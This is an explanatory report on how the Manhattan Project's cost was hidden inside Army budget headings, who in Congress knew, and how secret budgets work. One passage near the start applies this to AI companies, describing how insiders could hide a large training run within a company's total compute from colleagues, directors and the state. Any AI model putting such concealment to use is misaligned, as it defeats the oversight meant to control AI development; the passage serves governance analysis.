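# Hidden megaprojects: the Manhattan Project's concealed budget, later black budgets, and what they imply for AI companies

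## What it means to hide a large project inside a budget

The Manhattan Project was the United States programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It cost about two billion dollars at the prices of the time, and the Army drew the money from funds that Congress had approved under general military headings. Patterson (1945), in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, reported that 120,000 people worked on it. The government seized land at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for a production site that housed about 75,000 workers, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*.

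Most of the legislators who approved the money did not know what it was for. Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson wrote his memorandum in February 1945, when members of Congress were growing restless. They had heard a good deal about the construction from their constituents but almost nothing about its purpose from the War Department. Wartime deference partly explains their ignorance, since congressional leaders assured colleagues that the money was for the war effort and was not to be questioned. But the Army also relied on features of public budgeting that exist in peacetime too.

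### How public money moves

In *A Glossary of Terms Used in the Federal Budget Process* (2005), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, describes the steps from budget request to audit. Agencies begin assembling their requests about ten months before the President sends a single budget to Congress in early February. Each agency then gives the appropriations committees a justification, a set of documents that explains what it wants the money for and, as *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023) notes, how it used the previous year's money. Each chamber has twelve appropriations subcommittees, each covering part of the government. They read the justifications, usually question officials at a hearing, and draft the bills.

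An *appropriation* is a law by which a legislature lets the government spend a stated sum for a stated purpose. Some appropriations define the purpose much more narrowly than others. A *line item* is a named entry in a budget with its own sum, and it may cover a single programme or everything a small agency does. Appropriations acts typically grant each account a lump sum for all the items within it. Congress puts its more detailed wishes into committee reports, which agencies usually follow but which are not legally binding unless the act adopts the wording. The binding text can therefore be broad even when everyone involved knows exactly what the money will buy, and an outsider who reads only the act cannot tell whether a broad item conceals a secret.

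After the vote, the money moves down through the executive branch. The Office of Management and Budget, the President's budget office, apportions it, usually by quarter or by activity. The head of the agency then issues allotments, which authorise subordinates to commit the government up to a fixed amount. When a subordinate signs a contract, the government becomes obliged to pay, though the payment sometimes comes in a later year. Some appropriations, but not all, lapse if the agency does not use them in time. A *carry-forward balance* is money that a legislature granted for one year but that remains unspent and available in later years. An agency with such a balance can keep working for a while without requesting more money.

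The law polices amounts closely on the way down. An official who knowingly commits more than an appropriation or allotment allows can face a fine or up to two years in prison. What the money actually bought is a separate matter, and Congress learns it mainly from the next year's justification and from audit, by inspectors general inside the agencies and by GAO outside them. (Some of this machinery is younger than the bomb. Inspectors general date from a law of 1978, but the single presidential budget and GAO itself go back to 1921.)

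A secret project has to get past both budget justification and auditors. One legal way to do this is to use *unvouchered funds*, which are accounted for only by an official's certificate instead of the usual receipts that auditors can inspect. *Intelligence Spending*, a 2007 review by the Congressional Research Service, traces the practice to a 1793 act that let the President certify secret foreign spending without specifying what it was for. A 1949 act gave the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) the same latitude, on its director's certificate.

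### The constitutional rule

Article I, Section 9, Clause 7 of the Constitution forbids anyone to draw money from the Treasury except under an appropriation, and requires the government to publish "a regular Statement and Account" of public receipts and spending "from time to time". Joseph Story wrote in his 1833 treatise, *Commentaries on the Constitution*, that the aim was regularity, punctuality and fidelity in the handling of public money.

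The requirement of an appropriation is easier to satisfy than it sounds. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) could lawfully draw its money from the Federal Reserve. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds CFPB's Funding Structure Constitutional* (2024) quotes the Court's definition, under which an appropriation need only authorise spending from a specified public source for designated purposes. "Expediting Production", one of the wartime budget headings that paid for the bomb, would probably meet that definition.

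The requirement to publish accounts looks harder to reconcile with secrecy, and the men who wrote it argued about that. In September 1787 George Mason proposed that the government publish its accounts every year. Others objected that full publication was impossible. James Madison persuaded the convention to replace "annually" with "from time to time", arguing that a rule that required too much would lead to a habit of doing nothing. James Wilson added that some financial operations could not properly be published at certain times. Mason still objected at Virginia's ratifying convention the following June. He accepted that military operations and foreign negotiations sometimes need secrecy, but he denied that the money spent on them ever does, and he warned that such loose wording might conceal it from the people forever.

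Courts have leaned towards the looser reading but have never ruled on it directly. In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), a taxpayer challenged the CIA's accounting by certificate. The Supreme Court held that he lacked standing to sue because he had suffered no particular injury, and it remarked in a footnote that Congress has full power to decide what agencies must report. In *Halperin v. CIA* (1980), the federal appeals court in Washington also found no standing, but it read the debates of 1787 and 1788 as leaving Congress and the President free to keep military and diplomatic spending secret. The Congressional Research Service concluded that a court would be unlikely to require the government to publish even total intelligence spending.

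In practice, then, only Congress can enforce the rule on accounts. That is tolerable when Congress itself has chosen the secrecy. Shortly after the CIA's act passed in 1949, Representative Carl Vinson told the House that transfers from other agencies were the only way to hide what an efficient intelligence service cost, so members had at least heard what they had agreed to. The bomb is a harder case, because a few leaders consented while the rest of Congress voted for the money without being told what it was for.

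### What an organisation can hide, and from whom

An organisation can hide that a project exists, what it is for, what it costs, or who is responsible for it, and it can hide any one of these while the others stay in the open. *Black budget* is the usual name for government spending whose purpose, amount or existence does not appear in the published budget. People near Oak Ridge could see that a project existed but did not know its purpose. American intelligence agencies and their general business are public knowledge, but by 2007 the government had released total intelligence spending for only two years, 1997 and 1998. Patterson did nearly the opposite in February 1945, when he told a House subcommittee in closed session how much the Army had spent on the bomb project but declined to answer several other questions about it.

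*Pass-through funding* hides who is responsible for money by listing it in one agency's budget while another agency controls and spends it. For example, Congress appropriates the CIA's money in the defence acts, and the President's budget office then transfers it to the CIA's director without the Defense Department's involvement.

It also matters whom the secrecy shuts out: enemies, the public, overseers (legislators and auditors, or a company's directors) or the organisation's own staff. Secrecy almost always starts with enemies, and the dispute is over which other groups must be shut out too. The House Intelligence Committee argued in 1983 that an adversary can frustrate an intelligence system merely by knowing that it exists, so a published budget might mean more to adversaries than to any citizen. In 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, the committee's chairman, Dan Glickman, replied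 in effect that hiding the budget total without a security reason only prevents taxpayers from knowing what they spend.

Wellerstein (2011), in *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget*, describes how secrecy about the bomb spread from enemies to overseers. Vannevar Bush, the scientific administrator who put the project's budget to President Roosevelt, reasoned that a secret from Germany also had to be a secret from the appropriations committees, because Congress leaked. He also feared that no committee would believe the bomb was more than science fiction. Wellerstein thinks Bush was probably right about that, but only the fear of leaks concerned the enemy. Deciding whether a long shot deserves public money is an appropriations committee's job, and secrecy kept the committees from doing it. Secrecy also had a benefit unrelated to Germany. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* treats it as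 the great advantage of secrecy that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project with the White House behind him, could make decisions with little regard for normal peacetime politics.

Secret projects use different methods for different audiences. *Cover* gives neighbours and the press a false but plausible explanation for an activity that nobody could hide outright. *Compartmentalisation* gives each member of staff only the information their own task needs. A *special access programme* is a US classified programme that limits who may know of it more tightly than its classification level alone would require. Such a programme need not exclude overseers altogether, and members of Congress can ask the Armed Services Committees about the classified parts of defence bills. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) credits the Manhattan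 Project with pioneering or refining most of these methods, including black budgets and minimal notice to Congress.

### A budget of 100 units

Money is easier to hide than buildings. Suppose a defence ministry publishes a budget of 100 units, split into four lines.

| Published line | Units |
|---|---|
| Pay and pensions | 40 |
| Fuel, food and transport | 20 |
| Weapons | 22 |
| Construction and production | 18 |

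The construction line pays for barracks and depots (9 units), roads and ports (4), ammunition plants (3) and a secret factory (2), but the ministry publishes only the total of 18 units. The factory accounts for 2 per cent of the whole budget and 11 per cent of the construction line. If the line was 16 units the year before, it has grown by an eighth, an increase hardly anyone would question during a war.

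The project is much larger relative to the economy of the district that gets the factory. Suppose all the wages and trade there come to a tenth of a unit a year. The ministry is now spending twenty times that amount within a few miles. Farmers lose their land, and thousands of newcomers need roads and housing. The choice of budget heading hides none of this, so a project can be invisible in the accounts even when people across the county are talking about its factory.

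Concealment also depends on the size of the project and the detail of the figures. A project of 10 units would have raised the line from 16 to 26, an increase of more than 60 per cent, and the ministry would have needed a story to explain it. If a committee obtains separate figures for depots, roads and plants, the factory makes up 2 of the 5 units under plants, so somebody is likely to ask what it produces. But a breakdown by type of expense, such as land and housing, can be accurate without revealing the project's purpose. Patterson recommended showing one angry congressman this kind of breakdown of the bomb project, believing it would satisfy him for the time being.

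### Four questions for each case

Secret programmes differ too much for a single verdict on "black budgets" to be useful, but they can be compared by asking who authorised the money, who could see the total, what was visible despite the secrecy, and how the project was revealed. The first two questions are separate because an official can approve part of a project without ever learning its total cost. Visible evidence includes land, labour and construction, along with any gap in the published figures that a careful reader could measure. A project may be revealed by a leak, an audit, a planned announcement or a history declassified decades later, and the route largely determines whether overseers learn of it in time to act.

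The questions apply to companies as well as states, but discussing companies requires a few more terms. An *insider* is someone whose position in an organisation gives them access to its money, machines or models. *Compute* is the amount of computing an AI project uses or has available, measured in operations, chip-hours or cost. A *training run* is one continuous use of many chips to produce or substantially change an AI model.

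The question now applies to AI companies because they divide large stocks of compute among many teams and purposes. A big training run might be hidden in a company's total compute, much as the secret factory is hidden in the ministry's budget line for construction. If a few insiders could start such a run without colleagues, directors or the state knowing, the people responsible for oversight might learn of the model only after it existed.

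## War Department papers: how the bomb money passed through Army appropriations

The government's first grant for uranium research, in February 1940, was $6,000. By the end of 1945, the bomb project had spent about $1.9 billion. Money for the early work came through research contracts, and nearly all the rest came from the Army's large wartime budget headings.

### From research contracts to the Army

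At first a small Committee on Uranium oversaw the work. The committee joined the National Defense Research Committee in June 1940, and in November 1941 the programme passed to the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), a wartime agency directed by Vannevar Bush. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, OSRD increasingly spent its time negotiating and managing contracts with research institutions and industrial firms. The spending was not hard to conceal at this stage because the contracts looked much like others for laboratory work.

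That changed when the project moved from running experiments to building factories. The Department of Energy, which now runs the American nuclear weapons complex, says that at the end of 1941 the project had "a clear goal, plenty of money, but too little time". The project began to expand quickly in the spring of 1942, and industrial firms received many new contracts.

President Roosevelt approved a role for the Army on 9 October 1941, and from March 1942 Bush arranged for the Army to join meetings of the programme, then called S-1. According to Atomic Archive, the Army was brought in because the armed forces could protect a secret better than a civilian agency, and because the Army's Corps of Engineers knew how to build on the scale the scientists now had in mind. Colonel James Marshall became district engineer in June 1942 and set up the Manhattan District. The Corps already worked through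 engineer districts, and the new one at first had much the same security arrangements as the others.

The move also solved a money problem, because the Corps was already spending enormous sums on construction. In September 1942 Leslie Groves was the Corps's deputy chief of construction, overseeing everything the Army built at home and abroad, when his superiors offered him the bomb project. In a memoir passage reproduced in the Isegoria blog post *It was much less than our total over-all spending in a normal week* (2025), he describes his disappointment. Planners expected the whole project to cost less than $100 million, which was more than almost any single job he supervised but much less than his organisation spent in a normal week. At that size, the project would have been easy to hide in the Army's construction spending.

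### Bush's request of December 1942

Three months later the estimate had roughly quadrupled. Groves drafted the report that Bush would send to Roosevelt, mostly following the advice of the Lewis review committee. However, he recommended skipping the pilot plant for the plutonium reactor (the "pile") and going straight to full size. On 10 December the committee also agreed with James Conant, one of Bush's senior colleagues, on an intermediate-sized plant for separating uranium with magnets. Bush submitted the report on 16 December.

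On 28 December, Roosevelt approved full-scale plants for plutonium and for gaseous diffusion (a second way to separate uranium), the intermediate magnet plant, and factories for heavy water. The government was now paying for several routes to the same material before anyone knew which would work.

Sources differ on how much Roosevelt was approving. Wellerstein puts Bush's estimate at $400 million, while the Department of Energy reports that Bush itemised about half a billion dollars in his 16 December report. The two figures may cover slightly different lists of plants. Bush told Roosevelt that $315 million still had to be found. If the total was $400 million, the project already had about $85 million, which is close to the total cost Groves remembered from September.

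Bush recommended that Roosevelt ask Congress for the rest of the money in the spring, as a sum "to be expended at your discretion", because defending any request for the project before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". The arrangement would have worked rather like the unvouchered funds that presidents had used for secret diplomacy since 1793, but on a much larger scale.

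Bush's proposed request for $315 million with no stated purpose would have revealed to every member of Congress that the President had a secret and roughly what it cost. The Army's method hid more. Under Roosevelt's directive, the project drew on money that Congress had appropriated for the Corps of Engineers, so for the time being nobody had to make a separate request. The later War Department papers describe the bomb money as coming from Army headings and don't mention a presidential fund. Bush got the secrecy he wanted, though apparently not by the method he had proposed.

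### The two Army headings

The first heading was "Engineer Service, Army", which Patterson described in February 1945 simply as money appropriated to the Corps of Engineers. The Corps built camps, depots, roads and plants for the Army, so money under this heading could pay for a uranium factory within the ordinary meaning of the words.

The second heading was "Expediting Production," which was meant to speed up the manufacture of war supplies, often by building and equipping factories. Patterson supervised it himself. Like the first heading, it described the bomb spending accurately but incompletely, since an atomic weapon is a war supply and the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford produced the material for it. Both headings were useful for hiding the project because neither named a site or a product.

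Federal bookkeeping rules did not prevent the Army from concealing spending on the bomb. According to a description of federal accounting printed by the U.S. Congress, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) determined what each appropriation could lawfully buy and prescribed account titles "briefly descriptive of such purposes". This procedure could stop the Army from charging a uranium plant to soldiers' pay, but if the Army charged it to construction, the account title would be correct and a reader would learn almost nothing about the plant from it.

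Patterson, who supervised one of the bomb's two sources of money, met three members of the House Appropriations Committee on 24 February 1945 and told them that he did not know the nature of the project. He vouched for it by citing Bush's support, the ability of the industrial contractors, and the fact that Groves spent all his time on it. Patterson may have been exaggerating his ignorance to end the questions.

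Broad budget headings could keep the project from Congress for only so long. Groves held that nobody should have access to information about the project merely because of rank or office, and he applied this to members of Congress as well as soldiers. The National Counterintelligence Center points out that he could keep to this rule only while the money came from funds already earmarked for the War Department. Once the project needed more, somebody would have to ask Congress for it.

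### Fiscal 1945: $600 million or $800 million?

In early 1944, project leaders estimated that they would need at least $600 million for fiscal 1945 (July 1944 to June 1945), 50 percent more than Bush had expected the entire bomb to cost. They concluded that some members of Congress would have to know. With Roosevelt's approval, they briefed a few leaders of both parties, who promised to steer the money through committee without revealing its purpose.

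Groves's comparison from 1942 gives a rough idea of why the Engineer Service money was no longer enough. If Army construction was then running at more than $100 million a week, it came to more than $5.2 billion a year, and $600 million would have been at most about 11 or 12 per cent of that. This is already as large as the secret factory's share of the construction line in the 100-unit example budget. The true share in fiscal 1945 was probably higher, because an army needs fewer new camps and depots late in a war than at the start, while the bomb project was still growing. This calculation relies on a remembered rate of spending, so it cannot replace the amounts Congress appropriated under the heading.

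Accounts of the period also disagree about the sum. The official histories give $600 million. House Speaker Sam Rayburn and Senator Elmer Thomas, who both attended briefings, later recalled $800 million.

The two may contradict each other less than they seem to. The project's leaders needed "at least" $600 million, so they could have asked for more. Secretary of War Henry Stimson also told Rayburn's group both the cost to date and the amount needed to finish the work. A politician recalling the meeting years later could easily have misremembered what one of those figures referred to.

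Actual spending slightly supports the higher number. Patterson put the total at $1.2 billion in mid-February 1945, and the final accounts show about $1.89 billion by the end of that year. The difference is $690 million over ten and a half months, or about $66 million a month. An annual budget of $600 million would have allowed $50 million a month, and one of $800 million about $67 million. But these months only partly overlap with fiscal 1945, and later spending cannot settle what Stimson said in 1944. The $600 million is the safer figure for the minimum the planners thought they needed, and the $800 million is best treated as a recollection.

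### The transfer of February 1945

By early 1945 the War Department was short of "Expediting Production" money too. Around 11 February Patterson and General George Richards, the department's budget officer, went before the House Deficiencies Subcommittee, which handled bills to cover shortfalls in earlier appropriations. They asked permission to move other War Department appropriations into "Expediting Production" instead of requesting new money.

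Transferring money between appropriations can help hide spending because the total doesn't change. Suppose Congress has granted an army 10 units for vehicles and 5 for production, and the army moves 2 units from vehicles to production. Production funding has grown by 40 per cent, but the total is still 15 units. The army needs no more tax money, and a newspaper that reports only the total would show no change. To notice the transfer, someone would have to read both lines, and would then have to guess why the army needs fewer vehicles and more production. In his memorandum, Patterson named neither the amount he wanted to move nor the headings it would come from.

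The Deficiencies Subcommittee got a fuller explanation than the public did. In closed session, Patterson and Richards gave the $1.2 billion total and said that the money was for the Manhattan District, that the President had directed the work, and that the war effort badly needed it. The subcommittee raised no objection. At earlier secret sessions, War Department witnesses had told the House subcommittee on military appropriations that the project was the reason for the large sums under both headings. Members who heard this knew that the headings contained something unusual, and in February some of them learned how much it had cost so far, but they did not learn what it was.

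Going back to Congress was still risky because a single member could draw attention to the project by speaking on the House floor, however well the accounts hid it. The full House was due to debate the subcommittee's report on Wednesday 28 February, and Representative Albert Engel, who sat on the Appropriations Committee, was angry that the department had refused to give him details. Patterson needed a decision by Tuesday night on what to show Engel.

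The National Counterintelligence Center says this dispute was over the department's request for fiscal 1946. But Patterson, writing at the time, described a shortage and a deficiency measure due for debate within days, which suggests the immediate issue was money for the year already under way. The following year's budget may well have come up in the same conversations.

### What the money bought

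*The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) gives the project's costs to the end of 1945 and divides them into "plant" and "operations", using a breakdown from Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's official history, *The New World*.

| Site or purpose | Cost, $ million | Share of total | Part classed as plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | 1,188.4 | 63% | 74% |
| Hanford, Washington | 390.1 | 21% | 87% |
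| Special operating materials | 103.4 | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | 74.1 | 4% | 50% |
| Research and development | 69.7 | 4% | 91% |
| Government overhead | 37.3 | 2% | 61% |
| Heavy water plants | 26.8 | 1% | 59% |
| Total | 1,889.6 | 100% | 73% |

Most of the Oak Ridge money went on two plants that separated the kind of uranium a bomb needs from ordinary uranium. The gaseous diffusion plant, K-25, cost $512 million and the electromagnetic plant, Y-12, cost $478 million. Each cost more than Bush's estimate for the whole programme. Hanford made plutonium. The special materials were mostly uranium, along with refined graphite and fluorine. The heavy water was a backup in case graphite failed in the Hanford reactors, and the project never used it on a large scale during the war.

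These proportions help explain why the Army headings fitted so well. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, received 4 per cent of the money. Oak Ridge and Hanford together received about 84 per cent, and nearly three-quarters of all spending was classed as "plant". Hewlett and Anderson did not define that term, but Wellerstein guesses that it covers construction and other one-off costs, while "operations" covers daily expenses such as wages and electricity. His guess cannot be exact, because 91 per cent of the research money was also classed as plant. Even so, the Army was mainly paying for big industrial buildings and their machinery, which the two headings were meant to cover.

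Atomic Archive puts spending by the end of the war at about $2.2 billion, some $300 million more than the total in Wellerstein's table. The higher figure may include costs from after 1945. The usual round figure of $2 billion lies between the two. Wellerstein's total is nearly five times Bush's estimate of $400 million.

The bomb was a small part of the cost of the war. Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, commented under Wellerstein's article that a Pentagon fact sheet put the total American cost of the Second World War at $288 billion. The bomb accounted for about 0.66 per cent of that. Spread evenly from Pearl Harbor to Japan's formal surrender, the total comes to around $211 million a day, so the whole project cost about as much as nine days of war. The B-29 bomber programme cost more. In the same discussion, Wellerstein estimated that manufacturing the 3,970 aircraft cost about $2.5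 billion, excluding development.

The bomb took less than 1 per cent of total war spending, which makes large sums look somewhat easier to hide than they are. But the Army had to find the money under two headings rather than across the whole war budget, and by 1945 it had run short under both.

### Silver, power and priority ratings

During the war, the project needed permission to obtain scarce goods as well as money to pay for them, because the War Production Board, a civilian agency, controlled how industry used key materials. The Manhattan District's *Priorities Program*, a volume of the project's own history, includes sections on a special AAA priority rating, relaxing government controls, and a War Production Board directive about power for Hanford.

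The volume also lists used machine tools and silver in place of copper among the project's conservation measures. Some of the silver went into the magnets of the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge. When the first magnets failed, engineers took one apart and found rust and dirt bridging the gaps between the silver bands in its coils. They blamed the manufacturer's poor cleanliness.

The project also needed a lot of electricity. Records found by the physicist Cameron Reed suggest that Oak Ridge used about 0.9 per cent of all the power generated in the United States, slightly more than the project's share of war spending. Wellerstein cites these records and thinks the widely repeated figure of one-seventh is much too high.

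All of this let more people outside the Army see that something was going on. A member of Congress might have read "Expediting Production" without stopping, but an official who had to give a plant in Washington State priority for power knew at least where the plant was and that it was very important, even if nobody told him why.

### Contracts and auditors

The District placed thousands of contracts, and its security officers advised on how secret each one should be. The District required some equipment to be made in one place and assembled in another. Plant managers had to divide orders for raw materials among several suppliers so that nobody could easily work out what the materials were for. This compartmentalisation meant that anyone who examined one supplier's records would have seen only part of an order. Security staff also checked the statements that contractors filed with the Securities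 and Exchange Commission.

None of this exempted the bomb money from audit. The War Department's *Administrative Audit Procedures for Cost-Plus-A-Fixed-Fee Supply Contracts* (1945) sets out the Army's detailed rules for auditing a common kind of wartime contract, in which the government repaid the contractor's costs and added a fee agreed in advance. Contractors had little to lose if costs rose, so checking those costs mattered a great deal. However, the manual covered the department's supply contracts in general, and it does not prove that auditors followed these rules at Oak Ridge.

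Without knowing what the building was for, an auditor could have checked that the money was handled honestly. He could have confirmed that a contractor had bought the steel listed on an invoice, that the price matched the contract, and that the appropriation allowed the purchase. But he could not have judged whether the project was worth the money. Whether the country needed both K-25 and Y-12, for example, depended on how well each plant's method was likely to perform and how soon the Army wanted a bomb.

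Some of the spending may have received lighter checks. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, a branch of the District's security division administered "certain confidential funds". The Center does not give their size, but they were at most a small part of the project's spending, the great majority of which went on plants.

In late 1944 Groves commissioned a classified history of the District, which grew to thirty-six volumes in eight books. Only a handful of copies existed at first. The Black Vault, a website that republishes government documents, lists a volume on fiscal procedures and a chapter on the District's contacts with legislators. The fiscal volume could not have helped members of Congress decide whether to approve the money in 1944 or 1945, whatever it contained about wartime audits.

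### Where the accounts stop

The final total covers the Manhattan District's spending but not the full cost of using the bomb, because the Army Air Forces also had to adapt aircraft to carry it and train crews. According to a reply under Wellerstein's article, this work, code-named Silverplate, cost $76 million in 1996 prices over the two years to September 1945. In that time the Air Forces modified 46 B-29s. The figure probably excludes the original price of the aircraft.

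The accounts also do not give a reliable price for one bomb. Wellerstein writes that nobody really kept track of such costs at the time, and most of the money had gone into plants that could keep making material for more weapons. Dividing the total by the number of bombs ready in 1945 would assign the cost of an entire industry to the first few bombs.

The site totals also do not show how much money came from each Army heading in each year. Without that breakdown, nobody can calculate how much the bomb added to "Engineer Service, Army" or "Expediting Production", or judge whether a careful reader of the published appropriations could have noticed. Patterson's memorandum confirms that both headings contributed and that the second ran short, but he wrote it to brief Stimson before a vote rather than to reconcile the accounts. It is also the War Department's account of the closed session. Patterson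 reported that the subcommittee had shown no opposition, but he could not know whether its members were satisfied or had decided not to press him.

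## Wartime correspondence and memoirs: who in Congress knew, who asked and what leaked

Patterson's memorandum is one of the few wartime papers that record what members of Congress heard about the bomb. Stimson and Bush also left notes, and one congressman left an angry letter. Much of the other evidence comes from interviews and memoirs by officers and politicians years later, and these accounts don't always agree.

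### The briefings of 1944

On 18 February 1944 Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, met Speaker Sam Rayburn, House majority leader John McCormack and minority leader Joseph Martin in Rayburn's office. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, Stimson went over the project's history and cost, Bush explained the science and how destructive the weapon would probably be, and Marshall described its place in Allied strategy. The three congressmen thought the bomb worth its high price and promised to handle the money in committee without revealing its purpose. Bush found the meeting "most reassuring".

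Four senators heard the same case in June: the majority and minority leaders, Alben Barkley and Wallace White, and the two senior members of the military appropriations subcommittee, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges. Marshall was out of town, so the budget officer, General Richards, took his place. Stimson recalled that the senators were very much impressed and promised to keep "absolute silence" and prevent public discussion.

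Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the *New York Times* congressional reporter Catie Edmondson, describes some of the lawmakers' experiences of these meetings. Rayburn said later that he had never heard of Bush before. Thomas wrote in his memoir that the word "fission" was new to him. One senator got a call an hour beforehand, with instructions not to tell even his staff where he was going. With little notice, no staff and no background, the seven could judge little except the people asking. The War Department seems to have understood this, since Stimson wrote in his diary how disappointed he was that Marshall would miss the Senate meeting.

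The leaders kept their promise. Edmondson read the floor debates on the 1944 military spending bill and found that nobody had questioned the bomb money, though one senator objected to a provision he thought had nothing to do with the military. She could not tell whether the leaders had quietened their colleagues beforehand or whether "Expediting Production" had attracted no attention.

Rayburn also told a historian that he once saw one of the seven talking to a reporter and looking guilty. Rayburn took the reporter aside and said a good American would not write about it, and the reporter never did. If Rayburn remembered this correctly, the secret leaked even from this small group, and it stayed out of print because the reporter cooperated.

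### Seven who knew the purpose

The usual claim that only seven members of Congress knew comes from adding up the members briefed at two meetings. Seven is a fair count of those the administration told about an atomic weapon in 1944, but more members knew that a large secret project existed. Patterson wrote that he and Marshall had testified about it to House members in closed, off-the-record sessions. A count based on published hearings would therefore miss the members who heard that testimony.

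| Members of Congress | When | What the War Department told them |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Truman, as a committee chairman | June 1943 | That a site near Pasco, Washington, was too secret to investigate |
| Rayburn, McCormack, Martin | February 1944 | The purpose, the cost so far and the total needed |
| Barkley, White, Thomas, Bridges | June 1944 | The same case, without Marshall |
| House subcommittee on military appropriations | Various closed sessions | That a secret project lay behind some large requests |
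| House Deficiencies Subcommittee | February 1945 | The cost so far and the project's importance, but not its purpose |

Rumour spread the project's purpose further than the briefings did. Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* reproduces a letter that Representative Albert Engel wrote to Stimson on 23 February 1945. Engel had heard that James Conant and other scientists had sold the President on a scheme for "breaking down the atom". Someone had also told him that "a barrel of it would destroy Berlin and keep it burning for a year", though he found such statements far-fetched.

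So Engel had roughly the right answer but did not believe it. His subcommittee had heard of the project in general terms, but without official confirmation he could not tell whether it was a real weapons programme or money wasted on an unworkable idea. Bush had feared that Congress would react this way.

The letter also casts doubt on Patterson's statement, a day later, that he did not know the nature of the project. At the same meeting, he told Engel that he had seen one of his letters to Stimson and thought it indiscreet to dictate such a thing to a stenographer. This was almost certainly the letter about the atom, so Patterson had at least read the rumour, though he may have had no official briefing.

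### The Truman Committee

Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri, had become known for investigating corruption and incompetence at defence installations. In June 1943 his committee began asking about land purchases near Pasco for what became the Hanford plutonium works. According to the Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman*, Groves had Stimson ask Truman to leave the site out of his investigations. Truman agreed on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility for it.

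Patterson gave a less friendly account, writing that the committee had decided to visit the site and the War Department had refused to allow it. The two accounts may describe different moments. In late 1943 a *Washington Post* columnist reported that the committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State. Either the committee had returned to the subject or someone was still talking about the project.

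Truman's agreement made sense in wartime, but it left the committee with only the word of Stimson, who was answerable for the project, that it was sound.

By the time Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, Truman had known for almost two years that the War Department had a site near Pasco that it would not let him examine. The Department of Energy writes that Truman did not know the Manhattan Project existed until Roosevelt's death, but that is true only of the bomb.

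Truman received his first full briefing as President on 25 April. According to Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*, the meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes and covered a 23-page report by Groves on everything from the physics to the funding. Groves noted that Truman showed no concern about the cost. By then the Army had spent most of the money, so an inquiry into waste could no longer have saved much.

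### Albert Engel's threat

Engel, a Michigan Republican, was harder to put off. He turned up at military sites around the country looking for waste, and Thomas's memoir says he paid for the trips himself. He realised that something unusual was happening at Oak Ridge because the Army would not let him in or tell him why.

The War Department talked Engel out of a visit around the end of 1943. In his February 1945 letter, he threatened to fight the department's budget and air the rumours in public unless it told him the secret. The next day Patterson and Groves met him in the office of John Taber, a senior Republican on the Appropriations Committee. Representative Richard Wigglesworth was also there. Engel said it was his duty as an appropriator to ask what the department was buying. He told them he had "gone the limit" and would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

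The conversation moved to land, housing and roads. Taber and Wigglesworth, whom Patterson called most friendly, urged him to show Engel a rough breakdown of costs. Engel indicated this might be enough, though he still wanted to see the Tennessee site. He had come to ask whether the Army was wasting money and what the project was for. The breakdown could only partly settle the first question, since a fair price for roads would not show that the factories were worth building.

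Accounts differ on how the department won Engel over. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, Engel called on Patterson, and Stimson and Taber then persuaded Engel not to object on the House floor in return for a visit to some "outside installations". In the Nuclear Museum's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, recorded in 1965, Groves credited a letter that he and Stimson had spent an afternoon drafting, which he said "worked beautifully in every way". While they were drafting it, Stimson lost his temper and ordered his assistant Harvey Bundy out of the room for suggesting different wording.

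All these things could have happened within a few days. Patterson is the better witness to the meeting itself because he attended it and wrote about it the next day. But he wrote before the dispute was over, so his account cannot establish what ended it. Groves was looking back twenty years, and he recalled Engel threatening to make his speech "on the floor of the Senate", although Engel sat in the House.

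Engel made much the same complaint in 1943 and 1945, but in 1945 the coming House debate gave him a set occasion to make it publicly. The department had earlier refused him with little consequence, so the debate was what forced it to bargain.

### Two days at Oak Ridge

Patterson had already suggested a wider remedy in his memorandum. He wanted congressional leaders to choose two senators and two representatives "of outstanding discretion and reliability" to look over the two main sites. Stimson and Groves went to Oak Ridge on 10 April to prepare "for future trouble with Congressmen". Roosevelt approved the plan but died on 12 April, and Truman then approved it.

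In May five members of the House Appropriations Committee, whom Rayburn helped choose, spent two days at Oak Ridge. Clarence Cannon, the chairman, went with George Mahon, Buell Snyder, Taber and Engel himself. Groves and the district engineer, Colonel Kenneth Nichols, guided them. The National Counterintelligence Center reports that the members came home convinced that the government had spent the money well and ready to support the next year's request. No senators made a comparable visit until after Japan's surrender, when a group toured Hanford.

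Groves claimed that the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether the site needed more money. Edmondson advises skepticism about some of what he said, and she found no record of what Engel thought. Wellerstein calls Groves's later recollections of the atomic bombings "self-justifying to a fault". Still, it is plausible that the members dropped their objections, since Engel never made his speech.

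The tour was still a concession. Members could see that the factories existed and that contractors had not pocketed the money. But they saw only what their hosts chose to show them, and the War Department had already spent most of the money. Nobody could know whether the bomb would work until the first test in July.

### What half a million workers could see

Much of the pressure on Congress came from ordinary people. Patterson thought gossip was inevitable when such a large project struggled to recruit and had "an air of mystery about it". The stories that reached members were mostly about waste and expensive housing.

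Patterson's figure of 120,000 workers understates how many people had seen the sites, because it counts only those employed at one time. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, shows from a once-secret personnel report that contractors' employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. But the project had made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, and Wellerstein estimates that around 485,000 of them came before the war ended.

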